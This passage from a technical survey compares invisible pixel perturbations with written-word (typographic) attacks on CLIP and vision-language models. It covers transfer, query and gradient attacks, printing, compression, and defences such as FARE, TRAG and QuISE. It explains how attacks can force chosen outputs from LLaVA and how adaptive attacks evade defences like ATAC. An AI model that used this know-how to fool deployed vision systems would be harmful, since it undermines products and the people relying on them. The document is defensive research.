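Gradient-based perturbations also overrode stickers with the wrong label. In one case, a sticker reading "D E E R" made CLIP classify a bird as a deer, and a perturbation then made it classify the picture as an automobile with a probability of 98%. When Fort changed only the pixels outside the sticker, the probability was still 96%. When Fort changed only the sticker's pixels, attacks with the same perturbation budget often failed, and CLIP could still recognize the word. The attack could therefore outweigh the word with changes elsewhere in the picture, without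 making it illegible.

Fort then alternated stickers and perturbations on the same picture, and the most recent change seemed to determine the label each time. The model labelled a cat with a "T R U C K" sticker as mostly a truck. A perturbation changed the label to dog, another "T R U C K" sticker changed it back to truck, and so on. This makes sense if each perturbation is just strong enough to change the label of the current picture, because a new sticker covers some of the perturbed pixels and adds a word that wasn't there when the perturbation was computed.

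Perturbed stickers also worked poorly on other pictures. When Fort moved the deer sticker, with its perturbation towards "automobile", onto new photographs, both labels became slightly more probable, but the actual object remained the most probable. These are individual examples on very small pictures, without success rates, so they mainly show what is possible. The claim that "pixels beat text" is true for an attacker who has the weights and makes the last change. An attacker who can only query the model, or who has to use a surrogate, may not be able to undo a sticker's effect so easily.

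### Printing and cameras

Written words have their clearest advantage over invisible perturbations when an attacker puts a picture in front of a camera, because the attacker can't control every pixel as they could in an uploaded file.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed perturbed ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the pictures out automatically. They held the phone roughly straight, in normal indoor light, and didn't design the perturbations to survive printing and photographing. Each attack made Inception v3 misclassify some pictures it had classified correctly before. The table shows how many of those it classified correctly again after they were printed and photographed.

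| Attack | Undone at 8/255 | Undone at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| BIM, iterated | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterated, aimed at the least likely label | 86.3% | 72.2% |

The attacks that work best on a digital file survived the camera least often. Iterated attacks finely adjust neighbouring pixels relative to each other, and a camera blends those pixels together. If an attack raises one pixel by 8 and lowers the next by 8, a camera that averages the two records no change. Kurakin and colleagues also selected pictures on which the attack had been most confident, and BIM did worse on those at 8/255, where the camera undid 64.7% of the attacks. Each figure rests on 102 pictures or fewer, so the differences between neighbouring entries may be chance, but the overall pattern holds at both budgets. An attack counts as surviving if the label was still wrong, so these figures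 are little evidence of whether a targeted attack kept its chosen label.

Moving the camera makes an attack harder. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports that changing the distance severely disrupted most of the attacks it tested, since it changes the pattern of pixels that the model receives. The title is too reassuring, because an attacker can average the gradients over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions to look for a perturbation that works in most of them. However, such a perturbation usually has to be larger, which makes it easier to see.

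All of this evidence comes from older classifiers and detectors. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes earlier attacks on vision-language models as almost exclusively digital, and its own attack fools models in real scenes with controlled lighting instead of printed perturbations. It is still unknown how often a faint printed perturbation would fool CLIP through a camera. Smaller perturbations are enough to fool CLIP than ordinary classifiers, so somewhat more perturbations within a given size limit might still work after being printed and photographed.

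There is much better evidence for written words. For RTA-100, Azuma and Matsui put handwritten tags on objects and photographed them with an iPhone from between 10 centimetres and 2 metres away. They used tags in four colours and pens in four other colours. CLIP ViT-B/32 labelled only 47.20% of the 1,000 photographs correctly. RTA-100 has no matching photographs with blank tags, so we can't calculate what share of correct answers was lost, but SCAM, which includes blank notes, shows a similar effect on OpenAI's models. The strokes of a word are many pixels wide and contrast strongly with the paper, so blending neighbouring pixels hardly affects them.

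### Compression

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones. Suppose it rounds one amount to the nearest multiple of 40. If the original amount is 0 and the attack raises it to 8, rounding returns it to 0 and the change disappears. But if the original amount is 15, which would round to 0, the same attack raises it to 23, which rounds to 40, so compression turns a change of 8 into a change of 40. An attacker who knows about the compression can look for changes that it enlarges.

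Experiments on ResNet50, again trained on ImageNet, fit this. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), an attack that ignored JPEG worked only when the compression was light, at quality settings of 75 and 95. When the attack accounted for the compression in calculating gradients, no setting defended the model successfully, although the best ones still left an accuracy of about 20% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, used stronger attacks. It replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation, because true rounding has no useful gradient, and cut the accuracy to 0.24%.

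Adapting an attack to compression doesn't always restore its full effect. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks robot-control models with a visible patch. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, and an adapted version reached only 28.7%.

A query attack may adapt to compression even if the attacker hasn't planned for it. If the service compresses each upload before running the model, the scores already include the effect of compression, so the attack keeps only changes that still work afterward. Dong and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that applied JPEG compression to its inputs. NES cut its accuracy from 80.9% to 2.1%, whereas perturbations made with BIM on another model left it at 58.9%. On ImageNet, however, compression sometimes helped considerably against query attacks.

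Nobody seems to have measured how JPEG compression affects written-word attacks on CLIP. It probably has little effect, since compression strong enough to make a large word illegible would also ruin much of the picture. Even without an attack, JPEG compression in RoZ lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 from 68.43% to an average of 50.01% across five compression strengths.

### What each attack costs

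The table compares these results. RoZ's pixel attacks were untargeted, so the evidence on how well pixel attacks can produce a specific wrong answer comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests with random target labels.

| | Gradient attack | Query attack | Transfer attack | Written word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The target's weights, as in Fort's tests | Scores for NES; only the top label for Liu, Zhang and colleagues' attack | Weights of another model, such as ResNet-152 in RoZ | None; Iranmanesh and Liu's attacker only has to know what kinds of object the robot fetches |
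| Queries to the target | None; Fort typically needed fewer than 100 steps on a private copy | About 2,400 in RoZ; a median of 11,550 for Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attack | None, although Zhang and colleagues' hybrid attack on Titan averaged 18,019 | None; Wang and colleagues chose the words at random |
| Visibility | Very low; 1/255 is enough, and most of Redgrave and Czajka's viewers missed it | Low to moderate; 8/255 in RoZ and 13/255 or 16/255 in most other tests | Moderate; Zhao and colleagues' viewers identified 42% of pictures at 16/255 | High; ImageNet-T has eight readable copies per picture |
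| Control of the wrong answer | 93% on ImageBind at 1/255 and 100% at 4/255 | 98% on ImageBind and 30% on Titan, both at 16/255 | 100% on ImageBind and 3% on Titan, both at 16/255 | 25.07% with 1,000 labels and 89.84% with ten, for ViT-B/16 in RoZ |
| Printing and cameras | About half of BIM's perturbations survived at 8/255 in Kurakin and colleagues' test on Inception v3 | Apparently untested | Kurakin and colleagues fooled a phone app with printed pictures but gave no rate | Good; ViT-B/32 mislabelled 52.8% of Azuma and Matsui's phone photographs |
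| JPEG compression | Poor if the attacker ignores it; otherwise good, with 0.24% accuracy left in Räber and colleagues' test | Often good; 2.1% accuracy left in Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test | Weaker; 58.9% accuracy left in the same CIFAR-10 test | Probably good, since phones normally compress the photographs they save |

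## Defences against invisible perturbations and against written words

A developer who builds on CLIP has to expect both kinds of attack, but researchers have mostly developed defences against one at a time. They defend against small pixel changes by training the image encoder on attacked pictures, correcting its output or trying to detect attacked pictures. They defend against written words by changing the label texts, the encoder or the picture itself.

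### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial fine-tuning continues CLIP's training with an attack in every step. PGD alters a batch of pictures to disrupt the current image encoder as much as possible, and the training procedure then adjusts that encoder to handle the altered pictures better, leaving the text encoder unchanged. The next attack targets the adjusted image encoder, so learning to ignore old perturbations isn't enough.

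TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, trains the encoder to keep the right text closest to the attacked picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon}\;-\log p_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)$$

Here θ denotes the image encoder's weights and $p_{y_i}$ the probability of the correct ImageNet label. The inner maximization is the untargeted attack described earlier, and the outer minimization trains the encoder.

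Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. It trains only against the texts of ImageNet's labels, so it can distort how pictures relate to every other text. After TeCoA training at 2/255, ViT-L/14's accuracy on unattacked ImageNet pictures rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, but its accuracy at telling car models apart fell from 77.9% to 50.1%. The loss also depends only on the direction of an embedding, so the embedding's length can change during training. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it can affect multimodal language models, which use the embeddings without scaling them to length 1.

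Their own method, FARE (2024), avoids labels and texts altogether. It trains the encoder to give an attacked picture the embedding that the original encoder, $f_0$, gave the unattacked one:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon}\;\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta)-f_0(x_i)\|_2^2$$

If the two embeddings stay close, so do their similarities to any text $t$:

$$|\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),t)-\cos(f_0(x),t)|\;\leq\;\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2}\,\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2$$

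Schlarmann and colleagues prove this for unattacked pictures, but it holds for any two embeddings. If the original embedding has length 10 and the attack can move the new one at most 0.05 away from it, no similarity can change by more than 0.01. In the invented apple example, "apple" would keep at least 0.01 of its 0.03 lead over "iPod".

Real encoders don't come close to this. When Cui and colleagues scaled all embeddings to length 1, FARE's embeddings of attacked pictures were typically about 0.44 away from those of the originals. That is much too far for the inequality to guarantee any label, so the evidence for FARE has to come from experiments.

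In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests on 13 datasets other than ImageNet, undefended ViT-L/14 scored 73.1% without an attack and 0.0% under attack at 2/255. After training at 2/255, TeCoA scored 60.0% without an attack and 43.6% under the same attack, while FARE scored 67.0% and 43.1%. FARE was nearly as robust as TeCoA and lost about half as much ordinary accuracy. TeCoA was more robust at 4/255, twice the perturbation size used in training, scoring 27.0% to FARE's 20.5%. Both methods need only two passes through ImageNet, which take about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

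FARE's encoder can also replace the original in LLaVA without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, with 25 pictures for each and 10,000 attack steps per picture. Every attempt on the original encoder succeeded at 2/255, but none succeeded on encoders trained at 4/255, even when the attack used 4/255. Forcing an exact sentence is hard, though, and attacks that only aimed to make captions worse could still do a lot of harm. At 4/255, they lowered LLaVA's average caption score with the more robust FARE encoder from 102.4 to 40.9.

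### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Most later methods also use the original CLIP as a guide, but they differ in which changes to the embedding they penalise. FARE penalises movement equally in all directions, although many directions hardly affect any label. Other methods penalise changes in the label probabilities. This focuses the penalty on directions that affect the labels, but it protects only the labels used in training.

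TRAG, which Cui and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to cover meaningful directions beyond that list. It slightly varies the text encoder's input for each of ImageNet's 1,000 label names and records the directions in which the text embedding moves. If $\Delta$ is the movement of a picture's embedding away from the original, the penalty is

$$\Delta^{\top} M_x\,\Delta$$

The matrix $M_x$ gives more weight to the recorded directions, particularly those from labels that resemble the picture. FARE's penalty is the special case in which $M_x$ weights all directions equally. TRAG adds the $M_x$-weighted penalty to TeCoA's loss.

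The table shows Cui and colleagues' results for CLIP ViT-B/32, averaged over 16 datasets. They tested each model at the perturbation budget used to train it. Each cell gives accuracy on unattacked images, then robust accuracy. The undefended model scored 65.60% on unattacked images and 0.35% under attack at 2/255.

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (2023) | 56.31%, 38.43% | 49.20%, 26.33% | 37.45%, 13.95% |
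| FARE (2024) | 61.90%, 38.66% | 57.09%, 29.34% | 47.74%, 17.88% |
| QT-AFT (2025) | 61.03%, 39.55% | 56.07%, 29.86% | 48.00%, 18.66% |
| AGFT (2026) | 60.94%, 43.18% | 56.35%, 33.60% | 48.97%, 21.41% |
| TRAG (2026) | 63.66%, 44.39% | 59.60%, 35.09% | 54.55%, 22.18% |

These attacks used the defended encoder's own gradients. The encoder is the whole defence, so the attacker knew everything about the defence, and the figures describe a realistic worst case. They are still upper limits on robustness, because each attack ran for only 20 steps.

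TRAG is the best of the five at every budget, but it is far from making CLIP secure. On the 15 collections other than ImageNet, an attack at 2/255 still changed more than half of the answers that the original CLIP had got right. Robust accuracy also varied widely between collections. It was 80.99% on the ten broad labels of STL-10, 11.40% on car models and 3.45% on aircraft types, probably because the correct label has only a very small lead when the labels are similar.

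Using a larger encoder helps about as much as three years of improvements in methods. On ViT-L/14, TRAG scored 70.78% without an attack and 49.54% under a 2/255 attack, where even TeCoA scored 39.99%. The approach also works on other CLIP-style models. In the caption-matching test described earlier, fine-tuning with TRAG raised SigLIP's score under a 2/255 attack from 1.0% to 62.1%, but lowered its score without an attack from 88.3% to 84.2%.

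All these budgets are well below the 16/255 of most transfer attacks on commercial models. But fine-tuning can stop a transfer attack if the attacker doesn't know about it. Schlarmann and colleagues computed perturbations of 4/255 on OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder and used them on LLaVA. The average caption score was 25.5 with LLaVA's original encoder and 115.9 with a FARE encoder, about the same as for unattacked pictures. FARE's weights are also public, so an attacker who suspected a product used them could use FARE as the surrogate.

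### Correcting the embedding afterwards

Some defences leave the encoder alone and correct its output for each picture. ATAC, which Su and Balogh published in November 2025, relies on the fact that flipping or rotating an attacked picture undoes part of the perturbation's effect. It makes five altered copies, one flipped horizontally and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. It then compares their embeddings $f_{x_i}$ with the picture's own embedding $f_x$:

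$$d_i=f_{x_i}-f_x,\qquad \bar d=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i,\qquad \tau=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(d_i,\bar d)$$

The paper subtracts in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, since its correction would then push the embedding away from the altered copies.

The five copies of an ordinary picture tend to shift the embedding in unrelated directions, so their agreement τ is low and ATAC does nothing. When a picture has been attacked, the copies tend to shift the embedding in the same direction, back towards where it was before the attack. If τ exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces the embedding with $f_x+7\bar d$, moving it by seven times the copies' average shift.

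ATAC raised ViT-B/32's average accuracy on 13 datasets from 0.11% to 80.94% against the usual untargeted PGD attack at 4/255. It lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 2.37 percentage points and increased the time to process 1,000 images from 4 seconds to about 18.

The 80.94% is suspiciously high, because CLIP gets only 62.57% right without any attack. The oddest case is Country211, where the model has to tell which country a photograph was taken in. With ATAC, CLIP was right on 16.45% of ordinary pictures and 65.55% of attacked ones. The improvement comes from the attack's use of the correct label, not from better visual evidence of the country. An untargeted attack pushes the embedding away from the correct label, so reversing the push moves it towards the right answer.

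Su and Balogh identified this themselves and tested attacks that reveal less to the defence. Across six collections, ATAC's accuracy was 81.36% under the usual attack, 54.13% under one that stopped as soon as the label changed, and 35.44% under one that targeted a particular wrong label. An attacker can choose a targeted attack without knowing about ATAC.

Su and Balogh also designed two attacks for an attacker who knows about ATAC. The first makes the copies agree on purpose, so that ATAC moves the embedding towards a wrong label. The second tries to keep the agreement below the threshold. On another set of six collections, accuracy fell from 76.67% to 7.21% under the first attack and to 24.25% under the second. Su and Balogh count the extra computing time these attacks need as an advantage of ATAC, but the attacks took only about 0.65 seconds per picture.

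The 7.21% is lower than the 22.18% that TRAG kept at the same budget, although the two papers used different collections. ATAC does much better in Su and Balogh's own comparison, where TeCoA kept 8.54% and FARE 4.14% under ordinary PGD. They had fine-tuned both on Tiny ImageNet, a much smaller collection of low-resolution pictures, which may be why these versions did worse than Cui and colleagues'.

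ATAC is therefore a low-compute obstacle for attackers who download CLIP, run standard PGD and don't suspect a defence. Fine-tuning is the better choice against attackers who expect one.

### Detecting perturbed pictures

A service could also refuse pictures that look attacked. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP's sensitivity to perturbations to detect attacks on other classifiers. Its detector, A4D, measures a picture's similarity to ten texts, such as "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image that contains tampering". It compares the picture's ten scores with those of 200 clean pictures and combines the ten scores along the direction in which the clean pictures' scores vary most.

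The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that A4D gives a random attacked picture a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Across four classifiers, A4D's AUROC was 95% to 100% on PGD at 8/255 and 94% to 98% on the Square Attack, but only 63% to 86% on DeepFool and a similar attack by Carlini and Wagner. Those last two attacks change pictures along the edges of objects, while the changes made by PGD and the Square Attack look more like noise, to which CLIP is particularly sensitive.

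A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of attacked pictures and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and one upload in a thousand is an attack. About 50 of every 51 flagged pictures would then be clean.

These tests also provide little evidence about protecting CLIP itself, because all the perturbations targeted other classifiers and CLIP acted only as the detector. Krakover and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about A4D, who could add the ten similarities to the loss and lower the detection score while changing the label. An attack on CLIP can also use perturbations of 1/255 instead of 8/255. Krakover and colleagues found that smaller perturbations shift CLIP's embeddings less, so they are probably harder to detect. Detection also depends on the exact wording of the texts, since "A noisy image" was useless although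 "An image with noise", which means nearly the same, worked.

### Teaching CLIP to ignore written words

Defences against written words address a different problem, because the encoder has read the word correctly and the developer wants to keep it from affecting the label. The simplest defence, by Azuma and Matsui, changes only the label texts by inserting an invented word before each label, as in "a photo of a {prefix} dog". The prefix has no spelling and is just a list of numbers that the text encoder processes as if it were a word. Training chooses these numbers so that an image of a dog with a note reading "mouse" matches "a photo of a {prefix} dog" better than "a photo of a {prefix} mouse".

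The training uses pairs of pictures, an original $x$ and a copy $\bar x$ with a wrong label printed on it. With $p$ for the probabilities from ordinary labels and $p'$ for those from labels with the prefix, the loss is

$$L=-\log p'_y(\bar x)+3\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p'(x)\big)$$

The first term rewards the correct answer on the copy with the printed word. The second term measures how much the prefix changes the answers on the original picture, and keeps the prefix from altering what the labels mean. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 55.43% without the second term and 60.91% with it.

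Two methods from 2022 change how CLIP processes the image. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau learned a projection, a matrix that multiplies CLIP's embeddings and tries to keep what the picture shows while discarding how words are spelled. PAINT, by Ilharco and colleagues, fine-tunes the image encoder on pictures with misleading words and then averages the new weights with the old ones:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

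A larger α gives the fine-tuned weights more influence and preserves less of what CLIP learned in pretraining. Azuma and Matsui used an α of 0.35 when they compared the three methods on ViT-B/32.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Printed words | Real photographs, three collections | RTA-100 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% | 47.20% |
| Projection | 49.50% | 37.44% | 63.61% | 57.60% |
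| PAINT | 59.63% | 49.93% | 55.00% | 53.60% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% | 58.00% |

Defense-Prefix gained 17.70 points on real photographs and lost only 0.64 on ordinary pictures. The projection gained nearly as much on the photographs but lost 12.05 points on ordinary pictures, which would be too large a loss for most products. PAINT did best on printed words, the kind it was trained on, and worst on real photographs.

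The average for real photographs somewhat overstates the gain from Defense-Prefix because it counts the three collections equally, although most of the photographs are in RTA-100, where the gain was 10.8 points. Weighted by the number of photographs, the gain is about 13 points. In a later test in *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), Defense-Prefix similarly raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on SCAM's handwritten notes by 13.0 points, to 79.3%.

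The prefix leaves the image encoder unchanged, so it also works in programs built on CLIP. Azuma and Matsui added it to RegionCLIP, which finds and labels objects in a scene. They gave RegionCLIP the objects' locations and printed a wrong word on each object. Its score on a standard test was 25.0 without the prefix and 41.0 with it. On images without the misleading words, it scored about 65.5 with or without the prefix, so the prefix recovered less than half of the loss.

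Later methods have improved on these results. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP to prefer the correct caption to the one that matches the written word. On printed words, it beat the best of the three older methods by up to 19.63 points. Other methods, such as Hufe and colleagues' Dyslexify, suppress the attention heads that pass on written words.

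Liu, Ye and colleagues compared several of these defences on five OpenCLIP models. Average accuracy on RTA-100 was 55.1% without a defence, 63.6% with Defense-Prefix, 66.1% with Dyslexify and 70.8% with the better of their own two methods for choosing heads. That method lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 0.4 points, and their other method lowered it by 1.0. They also report that *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), which adjusts simpler features inside the encoder instead of whole heads, performs about as well as Defense-Prefix.

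Most of the remaining accuracy loss on ordinary pictures comes from suppressing heads when the picture contains no text. Liu, Ye and colleagues therefore added a switch that suppresses a head only when its contribution to the picture's embedding is unusually large compared with its contribution in text-free pictures. On the largest model, this cut the worst loss on ordinary pictures from 2.9 points to 0.4, but average accuracy on RTA-100 fell by one to two points.

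All these comparisons use fixed sets of pictures, so the gains are probably smaller against an attacker who tests words on a private copy of the defended model.

### Finding the text and replacing it

A developer who can't change the model can remove misleading text from the picture. Lu and colleagues tested which changes to the text help most, using 600 attacked pictures and two multimodal language models. Average accuracy was 57.08% with the misleading text and 88.92% without it. Changing only the text's appearance, such as by blurring or rotating it slightly, raised accuracy to 64.64%. Deleting the text, covering it or changing its content raised accuracy to 86.57% on average.

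Deleting the text in a picture can also delete the answer, for example when someone photographs a shop and asks what it is called. To try to avoid this, QuISE makes two copies of the picture and, in each, substitutes different irrelevant words for any text that might influence the answer. It then asks the model the same question about both copies. If the answers agree, the text probably wasn't needed, and QuISE uses the new answer. If they differ, it keeps the model's answer for the original picture.

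Across four models, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the mistakes caused by misleading text, and spoiled about 1% or less of the answers that were right despite the attack. On SCAM's handwritten notes, it raised InternVL3.5's accuracy from 78.7% to 95.6%. GPT-4.1-mini already scored 99.1%, so it had almost no room to improve. Three of the models also answered about 9,000 questions that required no reading, on ordinary pictures, and QuISE made none of their correct answers wrong.

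On questions that do require reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80% of its original score with QuISE, so the check misses many of the cases in which the text matters. Simple deletion kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of the original score than QuISE on the three models that Lu and colleagues compared, though it defended slightly better against misleading text, by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

If a CLIP classifier's task doesn't depend on text, detection software could find and cover any words in an image before it is classified. But the software can miss words, and an attacker could use lettering that CLIP recognizes but the software doesn't detect.

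### Whether a defence against one attack helps against the other

There appear to be no published tests of TeCoA or FARE models on collections of written-word pictures such as SCAM or RTA-100. Tests of the written-word defences against small perturbations also seem to be missing, and Azuma and Matsui state that they addressed only written words. The tests would be easy to run, since the models and photographs are public, but for now, views on whether a defence against one attack also works against the other are based mostly on argument.

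Adversarial fine-tuning probably does little to defend against written words. It trains the encoder to resist changes of up to about 4/255 in each pixel value, but a black letter on white paper changes some values by almost 255/255, about 60 times as much.

FARE's objective may preserve the weakness. It rewards the new encoder for reproducing the original embedding of every training picture, including any effect of the writing in it. If the original encoder places a photograph of an apple with a note reading "iPod" close to the text "iPod", a perfect FARE encoder would do the same, and would keep giving that wrong answer under small perturbations. TeCoA at least trains towards the correct label, but few ImageNet pictures contain a misleading word to learn from.

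The best contrary evidence is indirect. Westerhoff and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Malik and colleagues in which LLaVA became more robust, including to some attacks with written text, when its encoder had gone through adversarial training from the start. This result may not apply to FARE, because training from the start can change an encoder much more than FARE's two passes through ImageNet. In Westerhoff and colleagues' own test, described earlier, a more resistant encoder didn't protect LLaVA.

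Fine-tuned encoders also seem to get worse at reading, which might make them harder to mislead with written words. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, LLaVA's score on general questions about pictures fell by 8%, from 74.5 to 68.3, when they replaced the original encoder with FARE trained at 4/255. Its score on questions about text in the picture fell by 26%, from 37.1 to 27.6. With TeCoA, the losses were 15% and 44%. But the questions about text often depend on small text, such as a distant street sign, so an encoder that does worse on them may still read a sticky note that fills a quarter of the picture.

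Written words would probably not trigger ATAC's correction, which requires its five copies of the image to agree closely. CLIP reads mirrored text poorly, so the one mirrored copy might reduce the words' effect, but the other four are only rotated and their text would mostly stay legible.

Defences against written words are even less likely to help against invisible perturbations. Defense-Prefix leaves the image encoder unchanged and gives the labels new embeddings, but an attacker with the weights can calculate gradients towards those just as easily. The projection only adds one more matrix for the gradient to pass through. Text masking does nothing, because a small perturbation contains no text to find, and QuISE then returns the model's original answer.

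A gradient-based attack can still use the rest of the network when some attention heads are suppressed. In the earlier invented example, "apple" was 0.03 ahead of "iPod", and a gradient step of 1/255 shifted the gap by 0.059. Suppose that removing the heads halved the effect of every pixel, which is a generous assumption for a defence that removes at most a tenth of the heads. A perturbation of 2/255 would still change the label. To withstand 4/255, the model would have to be about eight times less sensitive to the most effective perturbation than it was without the defence, and none of the written-word defences trains it to be less sensitive in this way.

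A developer who needs protection from both attacks would therefore have to combine defences, such as a FARE encoder and a learned prefix. The prefix would probably need retraining for the new encoder, and the combination might reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures more than either defence alone.
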